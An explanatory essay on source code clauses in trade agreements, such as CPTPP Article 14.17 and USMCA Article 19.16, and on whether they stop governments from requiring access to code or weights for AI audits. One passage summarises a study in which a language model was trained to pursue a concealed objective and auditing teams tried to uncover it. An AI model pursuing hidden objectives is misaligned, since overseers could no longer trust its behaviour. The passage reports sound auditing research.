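# Source code clauses in trade agreements and their effect on AI audits

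## What a source code clause is and how the first one was written, 2015 to 2018

A source code clause is an article in a trade agreement that bars a government from requiring access to, or transfer of, foreign-owned source code as a condition of letting software into its market. Source code is the text that programmers write to make a program, and most companies that sell software keep it secret. Many governments now want AI audits, in which a regulator or an independent party checks an AI system against legal, safety or fairness requirements. If a law requires an audit before a system can be sold, and the auditor has to read the source code, the law may breach the trade agreement.

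The first large agreement with a source code clause was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which twelve countries signed in Auckland in February 2016. The United States pulled out in January 2017. In March 2018 the other eleven signed a replacement, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which kept most of the TPP's text and came into force that December. The source code clause is Article 14.17 in both agreements.

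### Code, weights and what an auditor can see

Suppose a Japanese company sells Canadian employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Its programmers wrote source code that splits each CV into fields, rejects applicants with a career gap of more than two years, and passes the remaining CVs to an AI model for scoring. A compiler turns that code into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but that people can read only with great effort. Customers normally get the compiled program, or just a web page connected to it. The scores depend on a third component, the model weights, which are numbers learned in training that, together with the code that runs them, determine how the model behaves. Reading all of the source code would not show what the model had learned.

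An auditor with black-box access can only send the tool inputs and see its outputs. She might submit a thousand pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the scores. This can reveal a disparity without showing its cause. If none of her test CVs has a career gap, she also won't find the two-year rule, which may well disadvantage women returning from parental leave. With white-box access, she can inspect the system's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given CV), and look for a signal that correlates with gender and affects the score.

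The two-year rule, though, is in the source code, where a competent reader would spot it in minutes. A ban on demanding source code therefore directly affects that kind of review but not the paired-CV test. It is less clear whether the ban affects an auditor who wants the weights, because Article 14.17 does not define source code. Governments and companies began arguing about this only years later.

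### How the clause binds a state

Article 14.17 constrains governments, but only for software owned by "a person of another Party", meaning a national or an enterprise of another member country. Canada owes this protection to the Japanese vendor, but not to a Canadian vendor or a company from outside the agreement. A footnote in the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018), a copy of the treaty, rules out rights for non-parties. Since the United States left, an American AI developer that holds its code at home has had no claim to protection under the CPTPP, though it may have one under another treaty. If a subsidiary in Singapore owns the code, the CPTPP could protect it.

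Governments enforce the treaty against each other. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, Japan would first ask Canada for consultations, which must normally begin within 30 days. If the two had not settled the matter within 60 days of Canada receiving the request, Japan could require a three-member panel. The panel interprets the treaty under the ordinary international rules, and its findings cannot add to or reduce the parties' obligations. If the losing state does not comply, the other can seek compensation or suspend trade benefits.

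A government can demand consultations over another country's draft AI bill, but a panel cannot review the bill while it is still a proposal. Some chapters also allow a government to complain that a lawful measure has undermined the benefits it expected. The electronic commerce chapter, which contains Article 14.17, does not allow such complaints, so Japan would have to show a breach.

The vendor has no equivalent route. Article 28.22, in the World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), bars each member from creating a right in its domestic law to sue another member for breaking the agreement. Some early critics expected companies to get around this through investor-state arbitration, where a foreign investor brings a claim directly against a government. Kilic and Israel (2015), in *The Highlights of the Trans-Pacific Partnership E-commerce Chapter*, warned that such claims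 could lead to "heavy-handed penalties". The risk looks smaller than they feared, because the arbitration section covers breaches of the investment chapter's obligations, and Article 14.17 is in a different chapter. An investor would have to present a demand for code as a breach of the investment chapter, for example as an expropriation.

The effect of a breach inside a country depends on that country's law. US law is unusually explicit about the USMCA, the country's 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which also has a source code clause. Under section 102 of the act that implements the agreement, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, a provision of the agreement that conflicts with a federal law has no effect. Only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state or local law for inconsistency with the agreement. Nobody else can sue under the agreement,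 use it as a defence, or rely on it to challenge what a federal, state or local agency does.

If an American state required vendors of hiring tools to file their source code before sale, a Canadian vendor that objected could not refuse to comply and cite the USMCA in court. It could lobby the Canadian government to open a dispute with the United States. The US federal government could then sue the state, pressure it to change the law, or accept retaliation. The law would remain valid until a court ruled otherwise, but the federal government could challenge it under the USMCA, which no private litigant could do.

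Judging by Canada, the clause required little of most members when they signed. Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020), the government's official account of its obligations, reports that Canada amended no legislation as a result of the electronic commerce chapter. The clause constrains laws that had not yet been drafted in 2018, which include most AI audit laws.

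### The fear of forced disclosure

The clause was meant to address the concern that governments could make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. A state that obtains source code can pass it to a domestic competitor or search it for weaknesses to exploit. An example emerged during the TPP talks, in January 2015, when *The New York Times* reported that new Chinese rules required companies selling computer equipment to banks to hand over source code, submit to intrusive audits and build back doors into their products. China suspended the rules that April, after foreign companies and governments protested.

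The TPP wording probably came from Japan. Lawyers at the Software Freedom Law Center, which advises free software developers, traced it in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015). They found nearly the same language in a leaked draft of a separate services agreement, dated February 2015, where it was marked as a Japanese proposal that only Colombia opposed. Japanese electronics makers had long worried about losing trade secrets through source code disclosure. The lawyers also thought the article was added late, because it was in the electronic commerce chapter when it belonged more naturally in the closely watched chapter on intellectual property. They offered their account as informed speculation. It fits what happened in 2018, when the eleven remaining countries suspended a long list of TPP provisions, many from the intellectual property chapter but none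 from the electronic commerce chapter, so the source code clause evidently did not depend on American backing.

The same lawyers called the problem "non-occurring" and "non-foreseeable", and wrote that no one really expected a country to make market access for ordinary proprietary software depend on disclosure. The Chinese bank rules, then less than a year old, make that hard to accept as a general claim. It is easier to accept for the twelve negotiating countries, which did not include China. The eleven that remained were Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam. A promise among these countries could not stop China from demanding source code. Even if China had signed, the article might not have covered the bank rules, because it excludes critical infrastructure, which plausibly includes banking systems.

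Defenders of the clause reply that the CPTPP was designed to admit new members. Article 5 opens it to any state or separate customs territory that can agree terms with the members, and China applied in September 2021. On this view, countries that found the clause easy to accept adopted it early so that it would be an entry condition for later applicants. That is a reasonable strategy for a rule about China, but it means that the countries that gave up a regulatory power from the start were mostly ones that nobody had accused of misconduct.

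How much governments gave up by agreeing to these clauses depends on how often their regulators need source code. Borchert and Winters (2021) wrote in *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade* that protecting privacy, other rights and network security "will often require" access to commercially sensitive information such as source code. They added that companies must then be able to trust governments to keep it confidential. They thought the alternative, leaving worldwide enforcement to the big platforms' home governments, would require very high levels of trust between states.

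### Article 14.17, paragraph by paragraph

The article has four short paragraphs. The first forbids a member to demand "the transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software, or any product that contains it, in the member's territory. This applies when the software belongs to a national or company of another member. Canada's official account summarises the rule as a ban on requiring "disclosure", but the treaty wording is more exact. An inspector who reads the code on a screen at the vendor's office has had access to it, even without taking a copy. The ban also covers software inside other goods, such as a car or an insulin pump, as well as the applicant-ranking tool.

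The other half of the first paragraph, the list running from import to use, describes a market access condition, which is something a government requires before a product may be imported, distributed, sold or used in its territory. A rule that no hiring tool may be sold until an official has read its code is clearly such a condition. It is less clear whether a demand for code during an investigation, long after the sale, also counts, and much of the later dispute over audits is about this question.

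Paragraph 2 limits the ban to "mass-market software or products containing such software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. As Kilic and Israel pointed out at the time, the treaty defines neither term. An applicant-ranking tool sold unchanged to thousands of employers looks like mass-market software, while a version built to order for one bank probably does not. General-purpose AI models are harder to classify. A model with hundreds of millions of users is mass-market in the everyday sense, but the software may never leave the developer's servers, and customers may adapt it heavily. The infrastructure exclusion is also unclear. If a power grid operator and a florist use the same model, the wording does not settle whether a government may demand the model's code regardless of how it is used or only in connection with the grid.

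Kilic and Israel thought the exclusion was both too broad and too narrow, because it lets governments demand the code of communications networks, which they might use for surveillance, but not the code of everyday products such as home routers, whose security could improve if outsiders read it. Interest in seeing source code was not limited to governments that wanted foreign technology. Kilic and Israel noted that the US Federal Communications Commission was then considering a proposal to make router code public.

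Paragraph 3 contains two clarifications. Part (a) lets "commercially negotiated contracts" include terms about providing source code, so an employer can insist on seeing the ranking tool's code before buying it. Many open-source licences oblige anyone who distributes a modified program to release the code. Kilic and Israel feared that a court enforcing such a licence would put its country in breach, because nobody negotiates these licences. The Software Freedom Law Center's lawyers saw no conflict, and their argument is stronger, because a court that enforces a copyright holder's terms is not setting a government condition for market entry.

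Part (b) allows a member to require "the modification of source code" where software needs it to comply with laws that are consistent with the agreement. This is the closest the article comes to addressing regulation. The Software Freedom Law Center's list of exclusions includes disclosure required for regulatory compliance, but the paragraph covers changing code and does not mention disclosing it. Canada's account also gives the narrower reading. A Canadian regulator could order the Japanese vendor to delete the two-year rule, but it would have to learn of the rule without requiring access to the source code, such as through black-box testing, a whistleblower or the vendor's own documents.

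Paragraph 4 exempts requirements that relate to patent applications and granted patents, including court orders in patent disputes, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Kilic and Israel were concerned that it leaves out other court orders, since a court might also need source code to decide a discrimination or privacy case. A rejected applicant's lawsuit over the ranking tool would be such a case. A panel could take the express mention of patent orders as a sign that the ban can apply to other orders. One could argue that the ban doesn't cover any court order for evidence, because such an order is not a condition of sale, but then the exemption for patent orders would be unnecessary.

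None of the four paragraphs of Article 14.17 expressly lets a regulator inspect code. Two neighbouring articles, on cross-border data transfers and on the location of computer servers, each include a paragraph that lets a government depart from the rule for a "legitimate public policy objective", within limits, as Global Affairs Canada explains. Article 14.17 has no such paragraph. Malaysia and Vietnam obtained two years of protection from disputes over some of their electronic commerce commitments, but not over this one.

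A government that wants the code must therefore rely on other parts of the treaty. The electronic commerce chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying the ranking tool for its own hiring can ask for whatever it likes. Another article lets a member take measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. For ordinary regulation, a government has to rely on the TPP's general exceptions, which apply across the treaty and come from Article XIV of the World Trade Organization's services agreement. They cover measures necessary for aims such as protecting public morals or health, or securing compliance with laws on matters such as privacy. A government uses them as a defence once another state has complained, and it has to show that its demand for code was necessary. The USMCA, signed less than nine months after the CPTPP, has an exception for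 regulators in the source code clause itself.

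## How the exceptions for regulators changed from treaty to treaty, 2018 to 2026

Canada, Mexico and the United States signed the USMCA in November 2018, and it came into force in July 2020. Its source code clause, Article 19.16, has two paragraphs, compared with four in the CPTPP's clause. The first paragraph widens the ban, and the second adds a regulator exception, which lets public authorities demand code in stated circumstances.

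### Article 19.16 of the USMCA

The ban is not limited to mass-market software and does not exclude critical infrastructure, so it protects software built to order for one bank as much as a tool that thousands of employers buy unchanged. It also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), the US government's copy of the text, defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Almost anything a program does fits that definition. Suppose an American company now owns the applicant-ranking tool. The tool's rule on career gaps is an algorithm, because the program finds the longest gap in a CV, compares it with two years and rejects the applicant if the gap is longer.

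It is harder to tell whether a government could make the vendor explain that rule in plain English before selling the tool. If the ban protects the algorithm only as it appears in the code, the government could require an explanation. But the mention of algorithms would then add almost nothing, because protecting the code already protects the algorithms in it. A panel that wanted the mention to have some effect could conclude that the ban covers the rule itself, in whatever form the government asks for it.

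Under the regulator exception, a regulatory body or judicial authority may require a company to "preserve and make available" the code or the algorithm for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The state must have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A demand that meets these terms does not breach the article, and the state does not have to prove that it needed the code. The power to order preservation matters because vendors constantly update software, and an investigator may want the version that rejected a particular applicant.

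The exception permits demands for source code but does not require disclosure. A regulator still needs the power to demand code under its own country's law, and no member has to create that power.

The scope of the exception depends largely on the word "specific". It seems to apply to the whole list, because the list opens with "a specific" and the later items have no article. The regulator therefore has to point to a specific inspection, but that doesn't mean it must suspect wrongdoing. Bank supervisors examine banks on a schedule, and food inspectors visit kitchens that nobody has complained about. If the exception required suspicion, "inspection" and "examination" would add little to "investigation" and "enforcement action". A planned inspection of one named product therefore probably qualifies.

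A law that made every vendor deposit its code in case a regulator wanted it later probably would not qualify for the exception, because there would be no specific inspection when the code was demanded. A pre-market check, which a product must pass before sale even if no one suspects wrongdoing, is a harder case. If an inspector reads the code of each product in turn, each inspection is specific in the sense that it concerns one product. The vendor's government would object that any state could then justify a general disclosure rule by calling it an inspection, which would leave little of the ban. The regulator's government would reply that a confidential reading by an official is not the forced technology transfer that the clause was meant to stop. No panel has yet interpreted the exception's wording.

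The exception also specifies that the company makes the code available "to the regulatory body". This is odd where a court makes the order, since a private lawsuit may not involve a regulator. It also creates a problem for laws that rely on private auditors. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020) explains that a member must ensure that anyone to whom it delegates governmental authority respects the agreement. An auditor with delegated powers would therefore have to observe the ban. Whether the auditor could also use the exception depends on whether it counts as a "regulatory body", which the chapter does not define. It would be safer for the regulator itself to demand the code and hire the auditor as its confidential expert.

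The exceptions give less protection to laws that require companies to share code with outsiders. TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer groups, warns that manufacturers may invoke source code clauses against right-to-repair laws, which can require them to supply software tools or firmware to third parties. TACD says this depends on how the clauses are interpreted, which is correct because such laws mostly concern compiled programs rather than source code. But if a repair law did require source code, the USMCA's exception for regulators would not cover it, because a repair shop is not a regulatory body.

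Under a footnote, disclosing code to a regulator does not damage the code's status as a trade secret. Trade secret law generally protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, so without the footnote a company might fear that handing over its code would end that protection.

Canada's statement on how it interprets the USMCA repeats the exception almost word for word and reports no change to Canadian law. It does not address routine inspections. It notes that Canada and Mexico keep their CPTPP obligations to each other, so if a Canadian inspector demands a Mexican vendor's code before sale, the USMCA exception may cover the demand while the CPTPP, which has no regulator exception, still forbids it. An American vendor in the same position could rely only on the USMCA.

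Article 19.16 of the USMCA remains in force. After the agreement's six-year review opened in July 2026, the US Trade Representative announced that the United States would not extend the agreement in its current form. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) that this did not terminate the agreement. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026) from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, still listed the digital trade rules as unchanged on 18 October.

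### Six agreements compared

| Agreement and year of signature | Are algorithms covered? | Who may demand code? | At what stage? | What else is exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–Japan, 2018 | Not mentioned | Courts, tribunals and competition authorities; other authorities for intellectual property | When remedying a breach of competition law or enforcing intellectual property rights | Contracts and voluntary transfers |
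| USMCA, 2018 | Yes, if expressed in the source code | Regulatory bodies and judicial authorities | During a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Government procurement; information held by or for a government |
| US–Japan, 2019 | Yes, as in the USMCA | As in the USMCA | As in the USMCA | As in the USMCA, plus measures to protect the financial system |
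| EU–UK, 2020 | Not mentioned | Courts and tribunals; competition authorities; regulators protecting public safety online | No fixed stage, but competition authorities must be preventing or remedying a distortion | Intellectual property enforcement; voluntary commercial transfers |
| UK–Ukraine, 2023 | Yes, but not descriptions in prose | Regulators, courts and conformity assessment bodies | In furtherance of an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Remedies that follow; voluntary transfers; open-source licences |
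| UK–India, 2025 | Yes, but not descriptions in prose | As in UK–Ukraine, plus administrative tribunals | As in UK–Ukraine, or ensuing from such a proceeding | As in UK–Ukraine, plus government procurement |

The US–Japan agreement is closest to the USMCA. It also protects American developers in Japan, whom the CPTPP does not cover because the United States is not a member. The *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (2019), as published in "The World and Japan" Database, omits the words "to the regulatory body", so a court can receive the code directly.

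The European and British agreements in the table contain a broader ban. They forbid governments to require access to foreign-owned source code, whereas the CPTPP and USMCA forbid this only as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. A regulator that demands code long after a sale might argue under the CPTPP that the ban does not cover the demand, but under the European and British agreements it cannot, so it needs an exception.

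The source code clause in the EU–Japan agreement has few exceptions. FFII, a group that campaigns on software policy, criticised them as limited in *EU-Japan trade agreement enables Internet of Cheating Things*. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, made the same criticism and cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. The criticism is largely fair. The listed exceptions cover neither environmental regulators nor their purposes, so a regulator that wanted a Japanese carmaker's code would have to rely on the general exceptions.

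The EU and the UK left regulators somewhat freer to demand source code. Under Article 207, in the text from the Council of the EU, courts may demand code in any kind of case, and a regulator may demand it under laws that protect the public's safety online. The article does not list an exception for an equality regulator investigating the ranking tool. A data protection authority may still be able to demand the code, because Article 202 exempts measures on personal data and privacy from the whole agreement, provided that the country's law offers general routes for transferring data abroad. A demand to see how a tool processes applicants' CVs could plausibly be such a measure.

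Britain's own agreements moved towards covering algorithms. The UK government said its 2020 agreement with Japan went further than the EU's because it prevented the forced transfer of algorithms. The *UK Ukraine Digital Trade Agreement* (2023) settled the question that the USMCA leaves open. Its ban covers an algorithm embedded in source code but not the same algorithm in any other form, "including in prose". A regulator can therefore require the vendor to explain the two-year rule in writing, even if it cannot require the code.

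The Ukraine agreement also drops the word "specific" and lets a designated conformity assessment body, an often private organisation that checks whether products meet legal requirements, demand code. Companies usually go to these bodies before selling a product, which suggests that the exception extends to pre-market checks. The bodies mostly do routine certification, which weakens any objection from a vendor that such work is not an "inspection" or "examination". In return, the state must limit access to the code to people essential to the work.

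Britain and India signed their trade agreement in July 2025, and its source code clause follows the Ukraine model. A footnote in the UK government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade* confirms that the exception applies to demands "designed to promote algorithmic accountability". The demand must still support or follow an investigation, inspection or similar proceeding, so the footnote does not authorise a freestanding duty to publish code. But a regulator that had found discrimination could ask for later versions of the code to check that the vendor had fixed the problem. The chapter covers measures by central government and bodies to which it delegates powers, so the ban would apparently not apply to an Indian state acting under its own powers.

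### General exceptions and the right to regulate

A demand that fits no regulator exception may still be lawful under the general exceptions. The International Trade Administration's *Chapter 32 Exceptions and General Provisions* (2023) applies the same Article XIV defences to the USMCA's digital trade chapter as the CPTPP applies to its own. The defence most useful to an AI regulator covers measures necessary to enforce laws that are consistent with the agreement. Article XIV gives laws on fraud, privacy and safety as examples.

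In a 2005 ruling on American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body explained what "necessary" means. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the measure's effect on trade. The complaining state can propose a less restrictive alternative, and the defending state must then show that it is not reasonably available or would not give the protection the defending state seeks. Article XIV's opening words also forbid arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The United States persuaded the Appellate Body that its gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals, but lost on discrimination because it could not show that the laws treated domestic and foreign horse-race betting alike.

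If Canada made access to source code a condition for selling hiring tools, the United States would probably propose paired-CV tests instead. Canada could answer that such tests can miss the career-gap rule. The United States might then suggest requiring the vendor to list its screening rules, and Canada would have to explain why it could not trust the list. Both sides could cite the Volkswagen case. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads, without the source code. But Volkswagen had also deceived regulators for years, which is a good reason not to rely on its own account of its software.

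The negotiators could have spared governments this argument by agreeing in advance that certain software inspections are necessary, but they did not. In an annex to the same chapter, they did agree that measures needed against online sex trafficking, including a named US law, are necessary to protect public morals.

Governments have to prove less under some exceptions. Under the USMCA and the CPTPP, a member largely judges for itself what its essential security interests require. It might use this exception to demand the source code of an AI system with military uses, but hardly the code of a hiring tool. The US–Japan agreement also protects measures taken "for prudential reasons", such as keeping banks sound, so long as a government does not use them to evade its commitments. A Japanese financial regulator could rely on this to inspect an American credit-scoring program without passing the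 necessity test.

The EU–UK agreement has an article headed "Right to regulate", but it probably doesn't excuse a clear breach of the source code clause. In the copy of the relevant title in *Digital Trade*, from the law firm Travers Smith, the EU and the UK "reaffirm" their right to pursue aims such as public health, safety, and social or consumer protection. Under the next article, "nothing in this Title prevents" measures that meet the agreement's general, security and prudential exceptions. The EU and the UK would hardly have needed that second article if the right to regulate were itself an exception. A panel could still use the "Right to regulate" article to interpret an ambiguous word in the source code clause in a regulator's favour.

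Article 207 confirms that the general, security and prudential exceptions apply to measures in a certification procedure. A government that wants code before it certifies a product can therefore rely on one of these exceptions, but it must meet that exception's conditions. Under the Ukraine agreement, by contrast, a conformity assessment body that fits the regulator exception does not have to show necessity.

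### Government procurement

The CPTPP's electronic commerce chapter and the USMCA's digital trade chapter do not apply to government procurement. Global Affairs Canada confirms that the USMCA's Article 19.16 therefore does not cover government purchases of software. The EU–UK agreement has a similar effect because its ban does not apply when a company hands over code voluntarily, for example in a public procurement transaction.

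The exclusion covers only the government's own purchases. A ministry that buys the ranking tool can set terms for its own contract, but it cannot use that contract to inspect the version that private employers use. A rule that every hospital must buy only software whose code an official has read would count as regulation when applied to private hospitals, so the exclusion would not cover it there. A government's leverage also depends on how much it buys, because a vendor that sells mostly to private companies can decline to bid.

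The USMCA chapter also excludes information "held or processed by or on behalf of a Party", along with measures related to its collection. In the UK government's text of the UK–Australia agreement, the same exclusion explicitly applies to the source code article. Read literally, this could defeat the whole ban, because any code that a regulator collects becomes information that the government holds. A panel would probably reject that reading because the source code clause would then forbid almost nothing. The exclusion makes more sense when applied to a contractor that processes government records. The state can set conditions for handling those records, which might include inspecting the software that processes them.

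## Whether the clauses stop governments from requiring AI audits

By 2018, critics were warning that trade rules on source code could make algorithms harder to scrutinise. That October, the researcher Ansgar Koene presented a paper on the problem at the World Trade Organization's Public Forum. In January 2021, Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, presented a study to members of the European Parliament and the European Commission, which was then drafting the EU's AI Act. The University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021) summarises her conclusion that the EU's position on source code in trade agreements limited its ability to regulate AI in the interests of consumers.

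### The critics' argument

Irion (2022) argued in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that the regulator exceptions cover only individual cases that a court or regulator takes up once a product is in use. A law that makes every developer of a risky system pass an assessment before sale is a general rule, so on her reading the exceptions don't cover it. They also name only public authorities, which leaves out the academics, journalists and engineers who might examine a system independently. A government could still invoke the general exceptions, but it would have to prove its case, and she thought the lack of international standards for AI made it more likely to fail.

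Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, an Oxford-led brief based on evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, that a thorough audit needs access to a system's internals. Developers are wary of granting it because they fear leaks and bad publicity, so auditors usually make do with black-box tests. A weak audit can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Governments therefore have to compel access, and the clauses restrict their ability to do so.

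Jones and colleagues accepted that the UK–Ukraine agreement had removed part of the problem by letting conformity assessment bodies demand code. But the agreement does not define those bodies, so private AI auditors may not qualify. It also does not provide for trade unions or consumer groups that want to check a system before anyone uses it, or for disputes that go to mediation or arbitration instead of court. Unions and consumer groups mostly need to know what a system does and why it reached a decision, and the UK–Ukraine text lets a government require an explanation in prose. The clause would prevent them from getting what they need only if a law entitled them to the code itself.

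Public Citizen, a US consumer group, argued in its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) that a regulator may be unable to justify an investigation until it has seen the code. This objection applies only if the regulator needs grounds for suspicion, and the USMCA's exception also lists inspections and examinations, which normally don't require any. Public Citizen also compared the USMCA's clause to letting drug companies sell medicines without official authorisation. The comparison is overstated, because the clause restricts one kind of evidence that a government may demand, but the government can still refuse to license an AI system until it passes tests.

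Public Citizen's argument about the general exceptions is stronger. It counts only two successes in 48 attempts to use them under the World Trade Organization's agreements on goods and services. Some of those defences failed because a government had applied a justifiable rule unevenly, as the United States did with its gambling laws. A careful regulator can avoid that mistake, but the record is still a poor one to rely on. Jones (2023), in *Digital disruption*, cites Neha Mishra's more optimistic argument from 2021 that the exceptions leave adequate room for AI regulation, though even Mishra expected tribunals to struggle to tell legitimate rules from protectionist ones.

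The dispute has continued with each new treaty. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that the exceptions in the EU–India text, released in February 2026, are "largely reactive" and may leave Indian regulators unable to audit algorithms proactively.

### What an auditor needs to see

The usual starting point on what access auditors need is a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Jones and colleagues summarise it as saying that auditors may need white-box access to weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a model's results respond to small internal changes). They may also need "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. This information includes code, training data, documentation and the results of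 internal evaluations.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the case for giving auditors inside access, though not access to source code in particular. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. One failed team is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument.

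The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what officials may request when they evaluate a general-purpose AI model, including source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

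Source code matters most when the problem comes from a rule that people wrote, as with the applicant-ranking tool that rejects anyone with a two-year career gap. It also matters for the software around a model. For example, an auditor who wants to confirm that a safety filter checks every request would learn more from the code than from the weights.

Irion thought that code review was most useful in a targeted investigation of a known problem. Her example was Volkswagen, where American academics used it to find the code that cheated emissions tests. This weakens her objection somewhat, because the USMCA and the recent British agreements allow regulators to demand code in a targeted investigation. Her objection is unaffected under the CPTPP, which has no exception for regulators.

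### Whether weights and interfaces count as source code

None of these treaties defines source code, so a panel would start from the term's ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Irion quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* definition, "a program in a source language". The code that trains and runs a model easily fits that definition, but the weights do not, because they are numbers produced by training, and nobody writes or reads them as a program. They are more like a compiled program, which a computer also needs and people also struggle to read.

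There are also arguments that the clauses cover model weights. Irion points out that software can generate source code automatically, so weights are not ruled out just because no person wrote them. Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no agreed definition of source code, and they think a panel might reasonably read the term to include algorithms, training data and datasets. A developer's government could also argue that weights are often the company's most valuable secret, and that a clause against forced technology transfer ought to protect them. But that reasoning would extend the clause to every trade secret, and the negotiators chose a narrower term.

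The USMCA gives the developer's government a better argument that the weights are protected, because it also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". Running a model is a defined sequence of steps, and the weights supply the numbers for those steps. But developers normally store the weights in separate files, so the source code expresses the steps without the numbers, and an auditor who receives only the weights does not receive the steps.

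Recent practice also suggests that weights are distinct from source code. The European Commission's 2026 regulation lists the two separately. *Annex 7* of the AI Act gives the bodies that certify AI systems last-resort access to trained models and their parameters, and does not mention source code. CCIA, an association of technology companies, asked in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) for a new commitment against mandatory disclosure of weights, which it would hardly need if the USMCA clearly covered them already. These examples do not bind a dispute panel, but they are evidence of how governments and companies use the terms.

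Irion argued that the clauses also shield application programming interfaces (APIs) from government-mandated access, because programmers write APIs in source code. An API lets one program communicate with another, and auditors often use one to send requests to the system they are auditing. Jones and colleagues share Irion's concern and note that even black-box audits are hard to perform without an API. If Irion's reading is right, the clauses obstruct nearly every kind of audit.

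The clauses probably don't stop governments from requiring developers to give auditors an account for sending requests through an API, because using an interface does not reveal the code behind it, any more than using a cash machine reveals the bank's software. A law that made a developer hand over the API's own code could breach a clause. Irion predicted that the EU's draft Digital Services Act would conflict with the clauses by giving researchers access to platform data through APIs. The EU adopted the law in 2022 with researcher access included, and no trading partner is known to have brought a case over it.

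### One audit law under three treaties

Suppose Canada bans the release of any AI model until its developer has given an independent auditor the source code and weights. Japan would complain under the CPTPP on behalf of a Japanese developer, and the United States would complain under the USMCA on behalf of an American one. Suppose also that Britain passes the same law, and that Ukraine complains under the UK–Ukraine agreement on behalf of a Ukrainian developer.

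Because protection depends on who owns the software, Canada could apply the law only to developers that neither treaty protects. But the law would then not cover the American companies that develop many of the most widely used models.

The code that trains and runs the model is source code, but the weights probably are not, so the part of the law about weights could stand even if the part about code did not. The ban on release makes the audit a condition of market access, so the CPTPP (if the model counts as mass-market software) and the USMCA cover it. The UK–Ukraine clause would apply even if release did not depend on the audit. Canada and Britain could not defend the requirement by arguing that the code goes to a private firm, because the clauses forbid a government to require access, no matter who receives it.

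To use the CPTPP's exceptions, Canada would have to show that its demand for code was necessary. Jones and colleagues cite three trade law scholars, Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advised regulators in 2023 to demand code only where a system poses a high risk to public morals, public order, life or health. A law that covers every model goes against that advice. Canada would have a stronger case if the law covered only models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it might then also rely on the exception for essential security.

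A firm that the developer hires is probably not a "regulatory body" under the USMCA, so the agreement's exception probably doesn't cover audits by such firms. Canada would do better to have a regulator demand the code and employ the auditor. The exception in the UK–Ukraine agreement probably applies if only conformity assessment bodies designated by Britain may carry out the audits, but probably not if developers may hire any firm they like.

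The table shows how the answer changes with the law's demands.

| Required before release | CPTPP | USMCA | UK–Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to an independent auditor | Breach, unless a general or security exception applies | Probably a breach, unless the auditor acts for a regulator or a general or security exception applies | Probably allowed if the auditor is a designated conformity assessment body |
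| Code to a regulator | Breach, unless a general or security exception applies | Arguably allowed if the regulator inspects each product individually | Probably allowed |
| Weights only | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, though the protection of algorithms creates more doubt | Probably allowed |
| Black-box access only | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Under a law that requires developers to share only weights, an auditor may still need the developer's code to run an unusual model. Instead of sharing the code, the developer could run the model on its own computers and give the auditor tools for inspecting the activations.

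Governments can also require an audit without specifying what the auditor must see. American laws requiring audits of hiring algorithms need not involve code, although Public Citizen warns that the clauses may threaten them. New York City's law, enforced since 2023, requires an independent auditor to compare how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor and the company can negotiate any further access, because the clauses do not restrict commercial contracts. The weakness of this approach is that the company can refuse to grant that access.

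A government that wants one law for all developers must satisfy the strictest source code clause that protects any of them. Britain has joined the CPTPP, so an audit that complied with the UK–Ukraine agreement could still breach Britain's obligations to Vietnam or Peru. Jones and colleagues recommended that Britain use the CPTPP's review to seek better wording.

### How a trade agreement changed the EU AI Act

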